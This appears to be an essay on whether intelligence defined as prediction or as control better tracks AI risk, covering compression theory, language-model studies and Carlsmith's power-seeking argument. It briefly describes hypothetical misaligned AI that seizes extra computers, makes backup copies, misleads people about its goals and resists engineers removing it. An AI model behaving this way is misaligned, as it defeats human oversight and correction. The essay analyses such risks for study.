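# Prediction or control: which notion of intelligence matters for AI risk

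## What is meant by prediction, by control and by risk

Most formal definitions of intelligence in artificial intelligence (AI) research are based on either prediction or control. Those based on prediction measure how well a system predicts what it will observe or, equivalently in mathematical terms, how well it compresses it. Those based on control measure how well a system brings about outcomes, or how much influence its actions give it over the future. Humans have both abilities, and in everyday speech people call both intelligence. The difference matters for the study of AI risk, meaning the ways advanced AI systems could cause large-scale harm, because an engineer may be able to build a system with a great deal of one ability and little of the other. Anyone judging the danger must then decide which ability to measure.

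Prediction means assigning probabilities to future observations and scoring those probabilities against what then happens. Control means influence over what happens, through actions. (AI safety researchers also use "control" for the methods by which people keep AI systems in check. That is a separate subject. The control at issue here is the machine's influence over its surroundings.)

A weather forecasting system could correctly predict the next day's temperature, wind and rain for every town in the country, every day, and still have no means of acting. It could not close a road, seed a cloud or switch on a lamp. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without forecasting anything. It turns the heater on when the air falls below 20 and off when it rises above 20, with no record of past temperatures and no estimate of future ones.

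Most people would probably say the forecaster is far more intelligent than the thermostat. But in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) was willing to credit a thermostat with up to three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. *What is Intelligence?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, quotes a 1991 remark by the researcher James Albus that a useful definition should cover everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build. A thermostat would then have the lowest level of intelligence on the scale. MIRI's own working definition of intelligence is an agent's power to optimise the world according to its preferences, divided by the resources it uses. Under that definition, a forecaster that brings about no outcome would seem to score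 zero.

Which of the two would be more worrying if scaled up depends on what grows. A forecaster extended from weather to markets, wars and laboratory experiments would still have no means of acting, though the people who read its forecasts would. A fault in a thermostat with a larger heater and a hundred more rooms to control could do real damage, but nobody would have to outwit it. A thermostat would be more worrying if it kept the room at 20 degrees whatever anyone did, including opening the windows, cutting the power and pulling the device off the wall. It is hard to see how it could do that without forecasting something.

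### The basic terms

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts, and its environment is everything outside it that it can affect or learn about. An observation is a piece of information the agent receives from its environment, and an action is what the agent does in response. For a thermostat, the observation is a temperature reading and the only actions are "on" and "off".

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it has observed. Policies range from the thermostat's, which fits in a sentence, to a modern AI model's, which takes billions of numbers to write down. A world model predicts how the environment will change if the system takes a given action. The thermostat has none. The forecaster has something close to one, but it predicts only how the weather changes by itself, not how the weather would respond to the forecaster's own actions.

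Probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a system expects something. Information is measured in bits. Learning which of two equally likely things is true gives one bit, and learning which of eight equally likely things is true gives three. Learning that something with probability *p* has happened gives log₂(1/*p*) bits. A resident who gave rain a probability of 1/2 gains one bit on seeing it rain, and a neighbour who was more confident it would stay dry, and gave rain a probability of 1/8, gains three. A perfect forecaster gave rain a probability of 1, so it gains log₂(1), or zero, bits. Bits can also measure influence. If a switch has two positions and its effect always shows afterwards, its operator can put at most one bit into the world each time they set it.

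### Three things that control can mean

Calling a person powerful can refer to a skill (she usually gets what she sets out to get), a position (a great deal depends on what she does) or a tendency (she always seeks more power). People discussing AI also use the word in these three senses, and much of the confusion about whether intelligent machines would be powerful comes from switching between them.

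Goal achievement is control as a skill, meaning how reliably a system brings about a given outcome. The thermostat is very reliable, but for only one outcome. Available influence is control as a position, meaning how many different futures a system's actions could bring about, whether or not it uses them well. Connecting the same thermostat to a hospital's heating increases its available influence without changing the device. Power-seeking is control as a tendency to choose actions that gain or keep available influence. The thermostat has no such tendency, because its rule would never lead it to acquire a bigger heater or prevent its own removal.

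Available influence, the skill to use it and the desire for more can also occur separately in people. An inept heir to a fortune can buy a newspaper, close a factory or pay for an election campaign, and so immediately has more available influence than most people gain in a lifetime. But the heir may use it badly, so that the newspaper loses its readers and the candidate loses the election. Such an heir may be content to let the money dwindle, or may scheme to get hold of a cousin's share. A gifted organiser with no money has a good deal of skill but, for now, very little to apply it to.

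There is evidence of something like the inept heir in company data. Pérez-González (2006), in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, compared firms after a change of chief executive. Firms whose new chief was related by blood or marriage to the old one, to a founder or to a large shareholder had lower operating profitability and lower market value relative to book value than firms that promoted someone unrelated. The gap was pronounced where the family member had not attended a selective college. These are averages, so many heirs may still run firms well, but becoming chief executive evidently does not make someone skilled at running a firm.

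The political scientist Robert Dahl drew a similar distinction in *The Concept of Power*. He separated the resources a person could use, which he called the base of their power, from the use of those resources, and he regarded the base as inert until someone exploits it.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), who doubts one of the main arguments for AI risk, defends the distinction between position and tendency in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. The claim that an agent will seek power therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that power would be useful to it.

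European regulators make much the same division. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code has developers look for sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities. The Code, which appears in *AI Act Documents*, distinguishes capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are skills, such as offensive hacking or operating autonomously. Propensities are tendencies, such as "power-seeking". Affordances include a model's access to tools, computing power and physical systems, or in other words its position. Forecasting has a small place in the scheme, sharing one of the fourteen lines under capabilities with long-horizon planning and strategising.

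Keeping the categories apart is useful in practice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes affordances as resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as internet access or permission to run code, and recommends paying attention to them partly because people can act on them today. A developer who cannot make a model less skilled can still choose not to connect it to anything. Tendencies require different evidence. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), estimating how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires separately assessing the system's propensity to use it, and the science of measuring both capabilities and propensities is still young.

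Usage varies between sources, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists power-seeking under "dangerous capabilities", alongside deception and autonomous replication, although power-seeking is a tendency rather than a skill.

### Dangerous capability and power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is a good source for how the risk literature uses these ideas. It sets out a six-premise argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith defines a system as having "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at tasks which, when done that well, grant significant power in today's world. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Carlsmith grants that the standard is imprecise, since the power a task brings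 can shift as society and technology change, and treats it as closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one.

The more common term, dangerous capability, is broader. It covers any ability that would let an AI system, or a person using it, cause large-scale harm. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, gives a typical list:

- deception
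- developing or acquiring weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- cyber-offence
- AI development
- situational awareness (roughly, a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in)
- self-proliferation

The harm may come from malicious people, from a system with the wrong objectives, or from plain malfunction.

This definition leaves open whether prediction or control makes a system dangerous, because a person can supply the intent and carry out the actions. A system that could only predict which chemical mixtures will explode would count as dangerous if someone with a laboratory had access to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a narrow capability can become consequential when it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision. It also warns against reading too much into test scores, because doing well at a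 reasoning task does not establish that a system can plan, use tools or complete what it starts.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. It can be thought of as the number of options an agent has, and Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking". This notion of power is close to available influence. Carlsmith worries about misaligned power-seeking, which means "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways that its designers did not intend and that arise from problems with its objectives.

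Not all harmful misbehaviour is of this kind. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them because its objectives are faulty. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the harm has a limit, and engineers can step in. The misbehaviour would be of this kind if the system hacked into extra computers to work out better ways of supplying its favoured town, or resisted when the engineers tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith's other examples are making backup copies, getting access to money, and misleading people about its goals.

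To be dangerous, a system that tends to seek power must also be good at something that yields power, and must use that skill in the attempt. Carlsmith gives the example of a great hacker who writes poorly but tries to become powerful through journalism, and who is less threatening than one who tries to do so by hacking.

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that combine advanced capability with "agentic planning" and "strategic awareness". A system does agentic planning if it uses a world model to choose plans that serve its objectives and carries them out. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. The thermostat falls outside Carlsmith's class because it acts without a model, and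 the forecaster does because it never uses its model, however good, to choose an action.

### Both notions in the classic argument

The best-known early statement of the argument for AI risk, *The Superintelligent Will* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition covers both prediction and control, since planning and means-ends reasoning are about getting things done. Bostrom then argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and that intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, because those means are useful for nearly any goal.

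One step of that argument moves from prediction to control. Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals, and so to act in ways that achieve them. Recognising what would serve a goal is a matter of having an accurate model, but acting on it takes something further, and only the words "and so" connect the two. The step is harmless for an agent that is good at everything in the definition, but it may fail for a system that is superb at prediction and mediocre at the rest. Bostrom allows for something like this in a parenthesis, where he says that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

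Later writers have noticed that "intelligence" is used in several senses. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, identifies three in the book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can do, a quantity measurable along a single dimension, and the 2012 definition again. Carlsmith avoids the ambiguity by using "intelligence" only for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, deducing and remembering, and states that it does not mean achieving objectives. MIRI, by contrast, defines intelligence only by how well an agent performs, regardless of how it does so.

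This leaves three questions. Does skill at prediction or some form of control better track dangerous capability? Which better tracks power-seeking? And can a system be strong in one and weak in the other, or does enough of either produce the other? If the two always rose together, a good test of prediction would also be a test for danger, and the choice of definition would matter little. Otherwise, a system could appear safe on a test of one and still be dangerous because of the other.

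## Intelligence as prediction and compression

The case for treating intelligence as prediction starts with how much a system has to know to predict well. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. A reader who knows only English can predict that a name comes next, and one who skimmed the book can narrow it down to the suspects. A reader has to work out who did it to put a high probability on the right name.

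Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly by predicting text. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did come next. Sutskever thinks a model can keep improving at this only by learning about whatever produced the text, including people's knowledge, motives and surroundings. He has also used compression to explain why models learn so much from unlabelled data, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) notes.

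Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, made a similar claim about brains in *On Intelligence* (2004). If someone moved the handle of a front door by an inch, the owner would notice when reaching for it. Hawkins takes this as a sign that the brain constantly and unconsciously predicts what the hand will feel, and he regards such prediction as the foundation of intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, applies the idea to both brains and language models in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He includes an organism's predictions of its own behaviour, so his notion of intelligence extends some way towards control.

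These arguments are informal. The formal version depends on the result from information theory that predicting a sequence and compressing it are the same task.

### Why prediction is compression

Lossless compression means rewriting a file in fewer bits so that a receiver can recover the original exactly. If the sender and receiver run the same forecaster, they can use short codes for outcomes to which it assigns high probability and long codes for the rest. The best possible code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an outcome with forecast probability *p*. This is also the amount of information the receiver gains by learning the outcome.

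Suppose each of 1,000 days is either wet or dry. A guesser that gives both outcomes a probability of 1/2 needs one bit to encode each day's outcome, or 1,000 bits in all. A forecaster that gives one outcome a probability of 90% each day and is right on 900 of the days is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its record. It needs −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, for each day it gets right and −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits, for each miss. The total is about 469 bits, less than half what the guesser needs.

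Overconfidence increases the number of bits needed. If the forecaster had the same 900 successes but gave its favoured outcome a 99% probability each day, it would need about 677 bits. At 99.9% it would need about 998, hardly fewer than guessing would. A forecaster that gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred would need infinitely many.

No file can contain 0.152 of a bit, so these savings appear only when the sender encodes the whole sequence together. Arithmetic coding does this by turning the sequence into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose the forecaster gives "dry" a probability of 3/4 every day, and the weather is dry, dry, wet. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and keeps the first three quarters of it for the first dry day, leaving 0 to 0.75. The second dry day leaves 0 to 0.5625. For the wet day the sender keeps the last quarter of the remaining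 interval, from about 0.42 to 0.5625. The width of the final interval is 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. The four binary digits 1000 are enough to pick out a number inside it, and a receiver with the same forecaster can retrace the steps to recover the sequence. Likely sequences leave wide intervals, which take few digits to specify. The method adds fewer than two bits to the ideal length of the entire message, however long it is.

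A compressor can also be used to make predictions. To get a forecast from gzip, a common file-compression program, one can append each possible next symbol to the file in turn and measure how much the compressed file grows. A symbol that adds *k* bits gets a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that the quantity developers minimise when they train a language model is exactly the expected length of the text when compressed using that model, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

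### The shortest program and the ideal predictor

A sequence can be compressed no further than its Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A program of a few dozen characters can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes *K* by at most a fixed constant, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another.

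Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, turned this into a theory of prediction in the 1960s. Solomonoff's predictor combines the forecasts of every program that could be making them, and gives shorter programs more weight. The probability it assigns to a sequence *x* is

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · *q*(*x*),

where the sum is over all programs *q* that compute predictions, ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that program gives to *x*. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. As observations arrive, programs that gave them low probabilities lose influence to programs that did better. The scheme makes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, into arithmetic.

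It works remarkably well, in theory. Suppose that the data really come from some computable source μ. The program for μ is one term in the sum, so M(*x*) is at least 2^(−ℓ(μ)) · μ(*x*). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(*x*) ≤ −log₂ μ(*x*) + ℓ(μ).

The left side is the number of bits Solomonoff's predictor needs to encode the data. The right side is the number needed by someone who knew the true source from the start, plus the length of the program for that source. Solomonoff's predictor therefore needs at most a fixed number of extra bits, no matter how long the sequence becomes.

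Solomonoff published a theorem in 1978 that expresses the same fact in terms of errors. For binary sequences, the error at each time step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next symbol. The expected sum of these errors over all time steps is at most (ln 2 / 2) · *K*(μ), or about 0.35 times the complexity of the source. If the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so the predictor can be expected to make at most about 35,000 forecasts that bad, even over an infinite future. Because the bound is proportional to complexity, a more complicated world can take longer to learn.

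The theorem holds for passive observation, where the predictor takes no actions and its predictions don't affect the sequence it watches. An agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions and may never learn what the alternatives would have brought. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes passive prediction, in "non-reactive environments", as an essentially closed problem, but reports weaker results for AIXI, his extension of the theory to agents that act.

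Solomonoff's predictor is also incomputable. It would have to run every possible program, and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce an output. Real systems can only approximate it.

Hutter set up the Hutter Prize in 2006 to encourage better approximations. It pays people who beat the record for compressing a fixed extract of English Wikipedia, at first 100 million bytes and later a billion. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so an entrant cannot win by storing the text in the program. Hutter argues that compressing well is closely related to predicting well "and ultimately to act intelligently", so file sizes can serve as a measure of intelligence, which is hard to define. For Hutter, good decisions require predictions, predictions require models, and models come from finding regularities in past observations. This reasoning makes prediction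 necessary for intelligent action, but not sufficient. Hutter goes from predicting well to acting intelligently with the word "ultimately", as Bostrom does with "and so".

### Testing the idea on language models

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter, tested language models as compressors. They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut them into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and used arithmetic coding to compress each piece with a model's predictions. The largest model was Chinchilla 70B, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text. For comparison, they ran the general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2, the image format PNG and the audio format FLAC. They also trained some small models on Wikipedia alone.

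| Compressed size as % of original (Delétang and colleagues) | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small model (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla had the best result in every column, though its training data had included little or nothing resembling the images or the speech. (The paper's abstract gives even better figures for it, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) The small model did well on Wikipedia but more than doubled the size of everything else. The difference suggests that the large model had learned a general ability to find patterns in whatever data it was given, beyond the statistics of English.

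Under the rules of the Hutter Prize, however, Chinchilla would have done terribly. Its 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up 140 gigabytes. With the parameters included, the "compressed" files were about 140 times as large as the originals. A model of that size saves space only when it compresses far more data.

Language models that compress text better also tend to do better on other tasks. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 publicly available models on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, covering general knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Average benchmark scores rose almost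 in a straight line as the number of bits fell. The correlation was −0.93 overall, where −1 would be a perfect line, and about −0.95 within each of the three areas.

The link was much weaker when the text didn't match the skill, as when compression of general web pages was used to predict mathematical ability, or compression of code to predict general knowledge. The group also left one family of models out of the mathematics results because those models had probably seen some of the test questions during training.

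Later work on code found a curve rather than a straight line. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer coding models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and at first found no clear relationship. Many models were losing marks for badly formatted answers. After brief extra training to fix the formatting, and with a broader set of tasks, the relationship returned, but with the logarithm of the score following a straight line (correlation −0.956). They suggest that the earlier study covered only the tail of this curve, where it looks straight.

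For models of this kind, an observer could have learned most of what the benchmarks showed from a single number measured on raw text. The correlation across models does not show that better compression causes better performance, since developers who spend more on computing power and data get models that both compress better and score higher. The benchmarks also mostly asked for a short answer or a short piece of code, not a long series of actions.

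### Whether the link survives training for action

Developers usually make a language model in two stages. Pretraining on huge amounts of text produces a base model, which only predicts text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, reasoning that a post-trained model is no longer optimized to predict arbitrary text.

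*EvoLM* (2025) measured how well a range of post-trained models predicted unseen text and found almost no correlation with their accuracy on reasoning tasks. A post-trained model's prediction score is therefore a poor guide to what it can do.

The base model's score is more informative. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could control all the data and check every move. They trained models of between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve chess puzzles. The better a model had been at predicting human moves, the more puzzles it solved afterwards. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, rose from 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning to 0.99 after a great deal, so in this experiment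 training for success strengthened the link between prediction and puzzle-solving. They found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the models already favoured. On hard ones, it also raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% to among the top three, but in other positions it strengthened a wrong move instead. A score for predicting human players could not have shown which of these would happen in a given position.

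Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, note that a model with a better average prediction score can do worse after post-training, and they reproduce this in a graph-reasoning task. They argue that success after post-training depends on coverage, meaning whether the model gives enough probability to good answers, including rare ones. If a model produces a good answer a thousand times less often than it appears in the data, a hundred attempts will probably miss it, and reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that never appears. The average score can hide such gaps. The paper also proves that ordinary training on prediction tends to improve coverage faster than it improves the average score, which would explain why better prediction usually goes with better results after post-training.

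The closest evidence on agents comes from software engineering. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which base models would make good coding agents without first turning each one into an agent. They replayed records of strong agents successfully fixing software faults and reran the tests after every change to the code. They treated the first change that made the tests pass as the decisive step, and measured how many bits per byte each of ten base models needed to encode it, given everything that came before. The resulting ranking matched the finished agents' ranking on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, with a correlation of 0.964. Scores on HumanEval, a popular test of writing short, self-contained functions, had a correlation of −0.394 with the same results, so models that did better on it tended to become worse agents.

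Ten models is a small sample, and all of these results come from tasks with a clear test of success. Within those limits, how well a model predicts before post-training is a good guide to how well it achieves goals afterward.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

Solomonoff's predictor can be defined in one line, but no computer can run it. Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no predictor a computer can run is both nearly as simple and nearly as general.

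The proof takes any computable predictor of binary sequences and constructs a sequence for which it predicts every symbol wrongly. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor predicts after seeing the earlier ones. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, since a program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each prediction. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity, so a predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of at least roughly *n* bits.

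Legg also concluded from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems that, beyond a certain level of predictive power, probably around 1,000 bits, mathematicians working in a given formal system cannot prove that any particular program has that power, even though such programs exist. Researchers would then have to find very general predictors mainly by experiment.

Legg's theorem is an objection to the hope that a simple theory of intelligence would lead to a simple machine. It is a weaker objection to using prediction as a measure of intelligence, for reasons given in Legg's paper. The sequences that require complex predictors are all extraordinarily slow to compute. If a program can produce the *n*th symbol of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, as is true of any sequence people are likely to meet, then one short, fixed program can eventually learn to predict it, although that program would take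 far too long to run to be of practical use. Legg also notes that the theorem applies equally to reinforcement learners, because an agent that pursues rewards has to predict which actions will bring them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a definition of intelligence based on control.

### Some bits matter more than others

A more serious objection is that a compression score weights all bits equally. A six-digit keypad code has a million possible combinations, so it amounts to about 20 bits. Chinchilla's compressed version of the Wikipedia extract came to about 660 million bits. If two models differed only in whether they could predict the code, their scores on a file of that size would differ by about one part in 33 million, but only one model could open the door. A model could also save millions of bits by getting better at predicting punctuation and page formatting, with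 no effect on anything people care about.

The same problem arises in software. Yu and colleagues point out that two code changes can differ by a single character and get nearly the same prediction score, though one passes the tests and the other fails. They also gave base models multiple-choice questions, each with one change that worked and several that did not. When the option with the fewest bits per byte counted as the model's answer, the model's scores were a poor guide to how good an agent it would become, with rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.67 on two sets of questions. The correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.87 when the model saw all the options together and reasoned before answering.

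Defenders of the prediction view can reply that it isn't necessary to count every bit. When Yu and colleagues scored the models on every step of the agents' work, the correlation with later performance was 0.915, and scoring only the decisive step raised it to 0.964. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) drops the requirement to reproduce a file exactly. It measures how much extra information a whole system, including its tools and search methods, needs to produce a result that an observer will accept, so details that make no difference to the observer are not counted.

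Both repairs work by bringing in a goal. The decisive step counts as decisive because it makes the tests pass, and the observer needs a standard for accepting a result. Weighting bits by importance requires first deciding which outcomes are important, so the measure no longer captures only prediction.

A defender could instead argue that a good enough general predictor will get the important bits right along with the rest, without anyone marking them in advance. This is plausible for knowledge that recurs in the data, such as how electronic locks work or which mistakes programmers tend to make. It is much less plausible for a fact that appears once or not at all, such as the code for a particular door. To learn such a fact, a system usually has to go and look for it.

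### What the view implies about risk

If intelligence is mainly prediction, then much of what makes an AI system dangerous develops during pretraining, before anyone gives it a goal or any tools. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared base and post-trained versions of two models on software tasks, using a set-up that helped the base versions act as agents. The base versions already showed some agentic behaviour, and one often edited code and ran tests, but they were less reliable. After a failed test, they made a valid new attempt 32% and 28% of the time, compared with 64% and 57% for the post-trained versions. Because the base and post-trained versions ran under different set-ups, these figures are only a rough guide to what post-training adds.

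A base model that fails at every task may therefore be fairly close to one that succeeds, and anyone with a copy could do the remaining training. A developer who tests only finished agents would discover this late. Measuring how well the base model predicts well-chosen material, such as the decisive steps of a cyberattack rather than web pages in general, could give an earlier warning.

The models that change most in post-training are not necessarily those with the best scores beforehand. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can contain a lot of knowledge and still adapt poorly to complex requests. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning helps most where pretraining has left a model partly competent. In one of its experiments, accuracy on problems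 harder than any in pretraining rose by more than 22 percentage points.

The view is of very little help in understanding power-seeking. A log score measures how well a system's probabilities matched what happened, and two systems with identical scores could behave quite differently once someone trains them to act. Some researchers see this as an advantage and have proposed building a system that only predicts, so that it has no goals to pursue.

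Whether such a system would stay weak in other respects depends on how closely prediction and control are connected. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, conjectures that for agents with limited resources, learning to predict better and gaining useful control tend to go together across a wide range of tasks. The conjecture is untested, and Csaky allows for exceptions where prediction is easy but control is impossible. Astronomy has many such cases. For example, astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but cannot change when it happens.

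## Intelligence as achieving goals

The main alternative to defining intelligence as prediction is to define it by what a system achieves. McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, money and good equipment. A person can open a safe by working out its combination or by drilling through its door, but only the first takes much intelligence in McCarthy's sense.

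This definition is attractive partly because it counts knowledge only if a system can use it. A large library contains more facts than any person knows, yet few people would call it intelligent. The definition also weighs information by how much it helps achieve a goal. Learning the six-digit code for a door barely changes a model's compression score, but almost entirely determines its score for getting through the door.

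### Sutton's case against predicting text

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, uses McCarthy's definition to argue that language models lack a goal, which he considers essential to intelligence. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't affect which ones the model receives.

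Sutton also thinks that language models learn from the wrong kind of evidence. Someone who predicts that a glass will break when dropped can drop it and see. A model trained on human text learns what a person would probably write about the glass, which may be wrong. Sutton calls this a lack of ground truth. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can test its beliefs by acting on them, but text only records what people said. Sutton still wants machines to predict what will happen and then learn from what does.

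Patel pointed out that a chatbot will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that a different reply would not surprise the model, in the sense that nothing in the model would change as a result. Patel countered that models do adjust within a conversation, for instance by abandoning a failed approach to a math problem.

Patel (2025) argues in a longer reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous. On this view, predicting text is reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, where the reward depends on how well the model predicted the next token. Patel accepts that this teaches a model what people say, which may be false, but thinks it matters more that imitation helps the model learn from the truth later. A model with no training on human text would almost never solve an Olympiad mathematics problem by chance, so reinforcement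 learning would have almost nothing to reward. Pretrained models solved enough problems to learn from, and by 2025 they had reached gold-medal standard.

Patel's other example is AlphaGo, which began with human games and still became better than any human player. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, was stronger but used far more computing power. Sutton agrees that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but he says that in practice researchers who do so become attached to that knowledge, and others overtake them with methods that learn from experience.

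One-token reinforcement learning lacks the feature Sutton cares about most, which is that an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The training text already contains the next token, so the model's guess cannot change it. An agent writing a program or bargaining with a customer has to deal with the results of its earlier choices. Patel's claim that prediction is good preparation for action is better supported. It fits the experiments on chess puzzles and coding agents, where better predictors made better problem-solvers after further training.

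Sutton returned to the subject in 2026 on *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode with his former student and co-founder at the company Oak Lab. His main complaint was that language models stop learning once people start using them. A conversation gives a model new context but doesn't change its parameters. Javed allowed for a few exceptions, such as an autocomplete model that the code editor Cursor updates with user data. Sutton added that planning works in games and mathematics because programmers know the rules and can supply the model. He couldn't think of a system that had learned its own model and then planned with it, though he suspected there might be one.

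### Universal intelligence

McCarthy wrote in 2007 that nobody yet had a solid definition of intelligence that didn't refer to human intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one the same year in *Universal Intelligence*. Informally, they say that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

To make this precise, they needed a way to give any agent any goal, including agents that don't understand language, so they used reward. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number that indicates how well things are going. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change the guess.

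An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, the sum is over every computable environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

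Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A generalist that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the most complex would score about 0.078, or 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, picks the one with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

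The measure depends on expected success, so luck does not count. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if the player says "yes". After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will keep saying "yes", not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in round 13. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive, but across many such games, learning from experience does better.

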